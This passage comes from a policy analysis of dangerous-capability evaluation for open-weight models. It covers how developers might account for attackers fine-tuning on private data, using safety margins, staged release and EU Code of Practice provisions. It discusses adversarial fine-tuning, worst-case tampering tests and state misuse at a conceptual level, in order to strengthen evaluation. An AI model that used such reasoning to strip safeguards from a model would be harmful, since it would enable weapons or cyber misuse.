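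The experiment on protein models offers a rough guide for choosing m. In that experiment, adding the missing viral sequences could have produced about 2.25 times the gain from the permitted data alone. If an attacker's data were better than OpenAI's by the same ratio on ProtocolQA, the gain would be about 5.9 points instead of 2.6, and the score would be about 31, still far below the median expert's 42. The conclusion about this test would therefore hold with a margin of that size, but nobody knows whether a ratio from protein models applies to laboratory troubleshooting.

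Multiplying the observed gain doesn't work if the proxy data leaves out an important skill. gpt-oss gained almost nothing from its CTF training, so this method would give a margin close to zero in cybersecurity, even though OpenAI's data contained no real-world zero-days. A fixed margin avoids this problem, but its size would be largely a guess.

The main difficulty with a safety margin is choosing its size. A margin that is too small gives false reassurance, and one that is too large holds back useful models that would have been safe to release. A developer should at least choose the margin before seeing the scores, or it may settle on one that its model passes.

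### Widening access in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights and learn from a smaller group of users. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access, including through its own servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

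This approach would reveal more about missing data if early users could fine-tune the model on their own records through the developer's service. The developer could then run its dangerous-capability tests on the resulting models. This might detect a case like METR's biology start-up, because the start-up would have no reason to hide what it was doing.

An attacker with valuable secret data would be harder to catch. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't restrict fine-tuning data at this stage, since it wants to observe realistic misuse, and that without restrictions malicious users would have little reason to disguise their data. That may be true of people who are only testing what the model can do, but a state weapons programme is unlikely to upload its records to a foreign company when it can wait a few months for the weights.

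The drawbacks are the delay, the expense of running the service, and the work of testing many customers' models. Customers would also have to agree to these tests. A company under pressure from competitors would probably find the delay hardest to accept, although it could use the time to improve its own dataset.

### What current frameworks require

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring realistic training data. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says EU regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act.

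According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". The institute lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. On a strict reading, a developer that expects attackers to have private data would need comparable data. But the institute's summary doesn't specify the quality or source of the training data, so a company could probably defend fine-tuning on whatever data it had.

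According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires companies to have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies show this partly by comparing benchmark scores, which could be a weakness for open-weight models because two models with the same scores may respond very differently to fine-tuning.

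Two other parts of the code could help outsiders check training data indirectly. Companies must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks. A description of the fine-tuning data would fit in those records. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the code lists phased access, starting with registered users on the developer's own service, as an example of a safety measure.

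Tse and colleagues go further for open-weight models, calling worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release and saying that auditors need full access to the weights. They expect the most intensive testing and outside audits for models more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below that level.

Their framework describes well-resourced attackers as having "proprietary data", but doesn't specify what a developer should use in its place. It also states that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract from a model, which is true only if the developer's attack is at least as good as the attackers'.

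None of these frameworks appears to set a standard for the training data. Such a standard could require developers to tell auditors which skills their data covers, where it came from, how many tasks there are for each skill, and which known barriers to an attack they had no data for. It wouldn't have to specify hazardous tasks.
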